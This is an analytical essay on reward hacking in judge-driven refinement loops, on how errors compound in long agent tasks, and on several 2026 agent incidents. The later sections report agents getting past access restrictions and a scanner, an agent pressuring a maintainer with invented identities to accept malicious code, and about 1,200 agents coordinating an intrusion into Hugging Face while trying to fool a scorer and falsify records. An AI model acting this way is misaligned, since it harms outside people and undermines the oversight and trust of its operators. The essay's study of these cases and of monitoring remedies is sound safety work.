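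Wahi points out in the companion paper on reward hacking that a misleading sentence from one refinement loop may affect only one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. If refinement goes wrong for 1% of requests, 10,000 requests will produce about 100 flawed answers, probably with different flaws. A flawed shared prompt could put the same flaw in all 10,000.

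The limit on best-of-n applies to the choice of prompt, but doesn't limit how much the chosen prompt can change the model's behaviour. Choosing the best of 16 proposed prompts makes any particular prompt at most 16 times as likely to be used as it would be if only one were proposed. But the chosen prompt can make an opening sentence nearly certain, even if the old prompt produced it one time in a million.

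A saved prompt is also easier to repair than a model's weights. People can read it, compare it with the previous version and restore the old text, which removes the flaw from all later answers. But they have to notice the flaw first, and a flawed instruction, such as one to use standard legal terms, might look like an improvement.

Another of Wahi's loops adjusted the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings differed from human scores by 0.96 points on average. One proposed edit replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that the surrounding program couldn't interpret, so the program filled in a 3 for every rating. Since most of the human scores were fairly close to 3, the average error fell to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder prompt, a mistake that a person noticed.

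Four rounds of changes to the judge's criteria left its exact agreement with the reference scores at or slightly below the original 46.3%. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as evidence that constraints on how a judge answers work better than advice about what to value. That may be true, but the test covered only 54 sets of code files, and the final judge matched only three more reference scores than the original. A model had also produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

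Wahi's current system tests each edit on cases the optimiser hasn't seen, and lets simple mechanical checks overrule a model reviewer. In the largest test, scores rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the edits weren't just fitted to particular cases. Testing on held-out cases wouldn't rule out the preamble trick, because the same judge would overrate the same wording on new cases. A separate measure, precision at finding defects, revealed that trick. All these figures come from single runs on Wahi's own systems, most of them with fewer than 20 cases.

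### Refinement and best-of-n under the same evaluator

If written feedback makes a judge easier to exploit, refinement should raise the judge's score more than best-of-n does, without an equal gain in quality. A proper test would have people rate the outputs of both methods, using the same judge and the same amount of computing for each. A brief search found no such study, but several come close.

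Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Review, Refine, Repeat*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash turn rough sketches into web pages. One-round selection and refinement both used a score for how closely a page's layout matched a reference page. In refinement, the model saw its best and worst pages so far before writing the next one, and the procedure returned the best page. The table gives the layout scores.

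| Pages written | Best-of-n | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 |

Refinement scored higher than best-of-n throughout, but its lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.0. With six pages, it also scored higher on text similarity (24.9 compared with 22.9) and image similarity (19.1 compared with 17.7). Neither method was optimizing for these measures, so the gains are evidence against reward hacking. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed most of the randomness from sampling, best-of-n levelled off at about 21.9 while refinement still reached about 26, so refinement's advantage came from the feedback and not just from variety.

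The layout score is a much better evaluator than a typical model judge because it compares the page with a correct one. Feedback from running code has a similar advantage. In *KernelBench* (2025), which tests programs for graphics chips, refinement beat repeated sampling in five of six comparisons with ten model calls each.

In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored responses with a trained reward model, which is closer to a judge's opinion. In each round, the writing model compared its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, wrote a critique and produced five new responses. After two rounds, or 15 responses in total, GPT-4 chose the result over the best of 30 independent responses 65% of the time, and over the best of 60 about 58% of the time. The comparison counts only responses, so it leaves out the computation used to write the critiques.

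Other results from the same study suggest that refinement improved both the answers and their appeal to the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model compares responses, two rounds of refinement raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 16.8% to 40.5%. With a correction for response length, the win rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.0%, so much of the apparent gain may have come from writing more. But the same procedure also raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 61.8% to 71.2%, which longer answers can't do just by looking more thorough.

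The results are worse when a small model judges its own work without outside information. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Having the smallest model choose the best of its own eight answers was 8.0 and 11.3 percentage points less accurate than taking the most common one. With the largest model, the difference was only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Methods that asked the largest model to criticise and rewrite its answer were still 3.6 to 10.1 points less accurate than a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

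This suggests that revision is a worse use of a model's own judgment than selection, although Mirzaei didn't compare the two directly. One method had the model check whether its answer needed another attempt. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so the method never revised anything. This failure was easy to miss because the method used so few tokens that it still looked respectable.

Refinement seems to help most when the feedback contains information the model lacks, such as how a page differs from the reference or why a program failed. A judge with the same knowledge as the model has less to add, so its preferences make up more of the feedback.

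### How far the remedies go

On an optimistic reading, every part of the essay result suggests a remedy. An outside judge's scores stayed close to the human raters' scores, the gap shrank when the author and judge saw different histories, and the problem was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Many tasks also allow better checks than a judge's opinion, such as the exact scoring used in program search.

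The effect of these loops also seems to fade quickly. Most of the human scores stopped improving after one revision, and the choral-speaking essay soon came back unchanged. In Li and colleagues' work, the reward model's score rose most in the first round. This resembles the chains of 300 rewrites that kept returning to familiar programs. A loop that settles after two or three drafts may waste effort or spoil an ending, but its changes don't build up into something extreme.

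The main doubt about outside judges is that different models can make the same mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen model to write answers to school mathematics problems that the model itself would accept as correct. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three.

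This result shows that answers optimised to convince one judge can also convince others, although it isn't in-context reward hacking because training changed the weights. Zhou reports the same pattern without training when best-of-n selects answers in programming and competition mathematics. An outside judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the judge inside the loop, and using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee that.

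Zhou's experiment was also unusually favourable to reward hacking because the model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. If a fraction a of the answers is correct, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − a, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. When the model could reason step by step and began with an accuracy of 84%, the gap between the two rates after training was about 9 percentage points instead of 74. This supports the optimist's claim about stronger models, at least for tasks they already do well.

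Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. If the judge works independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

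Telling the judge to solve the problem again didn't work, because the proposed answer still influenced its solution. Having the judge commit to its own answer first worked, even when it could see the proposed one. This remedy requires a question with a definite answer and a judge that can usually find it. A college essay has no correct version for the judge to write first, so checking one still depends on a judge that hasn't seen the revisions and, at least occasionally, on human readers.

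## How ordinary actions add up in long agent tasks

In a refinement loop, a judge's comments change what the model reads before its next draft. An agent's own actions similarly change what it reads before its next step. Suppose an agent working on the median function misreads an error message and breaks the project by editing the wrong file. When it next runs the tests, it has to respond to failures it caused. Without a selector, the agent's divergence from its policy stays at zero, but the agent can still reach states it rarely or never met in training.

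### What one early mistake can cost

The classic analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each of the expert's decisions as a separate example, so the system only learns what to do in situations the expert encounters. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error takes the system into a situation missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors that lead to even less familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues' proof about unprecedented events relies on the same gap, since past behaviour can't show what an imitator should do after something that has never happened.

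Suppose a model trained to copy an expert makes a mistake with probability ε per step, measured in the situations the expert encounters, and the task lasts H steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total loss can be of order εH², and that no better general bound exists for behaviour cloning.

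*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for the square. If every bad step costs one point and the copy never gets back on track, a first mistake at step t costs H − t + 1 points. Weighting each of these costs by its probability gives an expected loss of

Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹,

which is at most εH(H + 1)/2. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a 300-step task loses about 4.5 steps on average and a 600-step task loses about 18, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss.

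At a higher error rate, an agent can spend most of a long task in unfamiliar states. If it has a 1% chance of entering one at each step, it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in 300 steps. If it never returns to familiar states, it spends an average of 206 of the 300 steps in unfamiliar ones.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves a version of the result in terms of KL divergence. Suppose each step earns at most one point and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the best possible total is 100. The theorem guarantees that a copy loses no more than 10 points only if its average divergence from the expert is below about 0.0000001 nats per step. A real copy could do much better than this, but a small divergence in familiar situations is still weak evidence about how a long task will end.

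These worst cases show how much loss a given error rate can cause, but a learner need not have that error rate. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, a learner could avoid all loss in Ross and Bagnell's own example after seeing a single demonstration. In addition to using demonstrations, developers train modern agents with reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts, which gives them practice in situations that their mistakes create.

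### How much recovery helps

Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so errors may grow more slowly than the square of the horizon. A coding agent that edits the wrong file will often see the new failures, restore the file and try something else. The table shows how much recovery could matter, assuming that an agent on track has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each step and an agent off track has a fixed chance of returning.

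| Chance of returning at each step | Average steps off track in 300 | Average steps off track in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 206 | 501 |
| 10% | 27 | 54 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 |

Even fairly poor recovery removes most of the loss, and the loss then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But the chance of leaving the track at least once in 300 steps is still 95% in every row, and once may be enough to cause permanent damage if the agent can do something irreversible while off track. Suppose each step off track has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing such damage. Over 300 steps, the chance of damage is about 18% without recovery and just under 3% with a 10% chance of returning at each step.

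Recovery also requires an environment where mistakes can be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, where there is no way to recover from a mistake, letting the learner ask the expert for advice during training gives no improvement over behaviour cloning. Mistakes in software projects are usually easier to undo because version control keeps the old files, but a message to a stranger or a post on a public site is harder to take back.

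OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a test of an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement and published it on the code-sharing site GitHub, although its instructions were to post results only to an internal Slack channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of later records built on it.

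The same case also shows a risk of recovery. To publish the result, the model had to get past restrictions on outside access, and it searched for an hour before finding a weakness. Earlier models gave up when they ran into such restrictions. The model treats a blocked action as another obstacle, so the persistence that helps it fix a failing test also helps it get around a safeguard. An agent corrects departures from the goal it is currently pursuing, which may differ from the user's goal.

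### Losing track of the instructions

Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal or respecting the limits on how to pursue it. Goal drift would make recovery much less reassuring, because an agent that has drifted has no reason to go back.

The simplest cause of drift would be forgetting. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that behaved as intended for longer. This suggests that some drift is an ordinary memory failure that developers can fix. But OpenAI gives no figures, so it isn't clear how quickly models forget instructions, how much the training helped, or whether its effect continues over still longer runs.

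Forgetting doesn't obviously explain the contest case. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post, one from OpenAI and one from the contest rules, under which participants submit on GitHub. It wrongly followed the contest rules. The final action, submitting an improvement to a contest, was very ordinary for an agent. The harmful step was getting past the restrictions, and a reviewer could have recognised it without knowing how the run began. The outcome was probably unlikely for earlier models, but we can't tell from one example how unlikely it was for this one. There is no sign in the account that the model was trying to raise a score, since it already had the improvement and was submitting it where the contest rules required.

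In another of OpenAI's cases, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was sending. OpenAI uses this case to argue that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. That may be true for an automatic filter that checks one action at a time. But the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read this would have known something was wrong at that step without seeing the whole run.

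OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. The replays sometimes differed from the original runs, and the company changed several safeguards at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from monitoring whole trajectories.

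### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents to work on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

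| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

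Some of these steps would be ordinary in other work, since coding agents often read about a project or propose a change to it. But inventing supporters for malicious code is clearly deceptive, and people with little context noticed a problem. The maintainer saw only the proposal and the accounts behind it, not the agent's reasoning or its task. This supports the view that the harmful step was visible when the agent took it. However, AISI warns that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on an alert person.

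Whether the outcome was improbable at the start depends on which outcome is meant. About one in five Mythos 5 runs included some unsanctioned action, so that was not rare. The sustained attempt to get malicious code accepted was mostly the work of one agent, so it may have been much rarer. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Runs that started after those messages appeared had a different environment from runs that started before, even though AISI had given them the same challenge.

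According to AISI, the agent was trying to solve the challenge, and there is no suggestion that it was trying to fool a scorer. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet.

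AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was affecting the real world. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it may have treated deception as a normal move in a hacking exercise. The deception would be just as dangerous, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it knows the people are real.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

The largest of the 2026 incidents also began with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents'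 messages and reasoning. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw gives an attacker no way in. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared system for downloading software, and it asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files through the system, and about 700 took part in the attack.

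At first, most messages were about valid solutions to the tasks, although the agents weren't supposed to be working together. By 10 July, most were about tricking the scorer. At the height of the attack on 11 July, roughly 60% were about Hugging Face. This looks like a clear case of goal drift for the group as a whole. It wasn't caused by forgetting, because agents kept referring to the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

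Some agents also drifted from their individual goals, volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks to collect information for others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but did so after others urged it to. This is hard to explain as the pursuit of an individual score. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, which might account for it.

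The agents were good at correcting one another, though most of this error correction made the group better at cheating. When some claimed to have found a pattern in unexplained system restarts, others reported counterexamples and the group dropped the idea. Agents whose experiments set off false alarms apologised and explained what had happened. They also corrected one another on ethics at least once. An agent asked whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan.

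The message board also served partly as a selector. Agents copied techniques that others had confirmed and moved away from those that had failed, much as an evolutionary search builds on its highest-scoring programs. After one agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Agents that arrived later could continue from these results without having to rediscover them.

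### The scorer that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had learned how to work out the correct flags, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't running that check. Much of what the agents did afterwards, including trying to falsify records and possibly the attack itself, was therefore an effort to pass a check they had imagined.

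In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI's own technical report puts more emphasis on finding solutions online. Most agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts overlap, but Wijk and colleagues judge that understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the sample.

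They based these figures on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications, which they didn't have time to check carefully. That model had also taken part in the attack, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the messages leave little doubt that the agents were very interested in the scorer.

The agents acted on a guess about what would score highly. They received no real scores to guide them during the attack, whereas in-context reward hacking with a model judge relies on such scores. The damage also didn't require a scorer to make a mistake, whereas best-of-n returns a bad output only if it scores highly.

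### How unlikely the attack was

One of the three investigators later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Experts' surprise is some evidence that an outcome was unlikely, but in this case the chance that a given agent would act this way was very different from the chance that at least one in the group would. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board unprompted. With 20,000 agents running, the chance that at least one would is 86%, and one board is enough if the other agents can find it.

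Starting a board seems, from the record, not to have been very unusual. Agents had set up another board five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. OpenAI's report traces the same kind of behaviour back to May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI wiped the shared system on 6 July, and agents had two new boards running by the end of 8 July.

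Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined it. In that context, joining was an ordinary action in the statistical sense that the model usually did it. But the whole attack also required several discoveries, including working credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software weaknesses. An agent starting on a solvable task with no board to read would probably have had a very small chance of getting that far.

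An action can be "ordinary" in this sense and still look harmful. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to join because it recognised malicious activity. Another gave its reasons for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

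The early steps give more support to the reading that harmless-looking actions added up to a harmful whole. A conscientious worker might look for a missing file, test what a shared system allows and ask for help. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated unusual network activity and traced it to agents using the shared system to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the system. People who saw some of the signs did not recognise how serious the problem was.

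Each reading therefore fits a different part of the incident. A monitor that judged single actions could have missed the first notes, but it should have easily caught an agent using someone else's credentials to enter a company's servers. The automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products wasn't running in these tests, but OpenAI says it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### Composition and trained habits

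Reinforcement learning had already selected for some behaviours during training, so these incidents don't clearly show that ordinary actions can combine into something dangerous without a selector. A dangerous sequence could result from composition at run time, where each action leads to a context in which the next one is natural. It could also result from a trained tendency to cheat or test boundaries, which would show up whenever the model had an opportunity.

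OpenAI's report contains strong evidence of a trained tendency. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Others received rewards for solving tasks by exploring parts of the system they weren't supposed to use. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that cheating and out-of-bounds exploration had both become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

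The differences between models support the same conclusion. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and five other models took none in 44 runs, although the comparison is less reliable because some agents reused earlier accounts. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this split is harder to interpret without knowing how many agents of each kind started.

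There is also good evidence that context mattered a great deal. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. When a task can't be solved honestly, every plan that succeeds breaks the rules, which is a more extreme version of the situation in the murderous shortcut game. OpenAI also found that running its models with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on these tasks. The weights were presumably the same, so the software and instructions must have made the difference.

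Even these results don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. A trained tendency to cheat when stuck would also appear mostly on impossible tasks, and longer runs give any tendency more time to appear. OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. This describes the run-time conditions well but understates how much training had prepared the models for them. OpenAI itself reports that training had rewarded out-of-bounds exploration and reinforced improvised communication between agents.

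The effects of training and task length can also multiply. If training triples an agent's chance of taking each of five harmful steps, the whole sequence becomes 243 times as likely. It then makes little sense to ask what share of the outcome came from training, since the increase depends on both the higher probabilities and the number of steps.

An experiment could still show how much training and context each contribute. Researchers could start an early and a late training version of a model from several points in a recorded incident: at the original task, after the model finds the message board, and just before it joins the attack. If the early version joins about as often as the late one after reading the same board, the context explains most of the behaviour. If the late version breaks the rules much more often when given only the original task, training is a better explanation. Repeating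 the runs with a solvable task would show how much the behaviour depends on the model being stuck.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run a test like this because they had no access to the main model, and their investigation didn't cover how its behaviour arose in training. Shortly before their work began, METR had called for independent investigations of root causes, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. OpenAI has put the research model's weights in restricted storage, so outside researchers would need its cooperation to find out.
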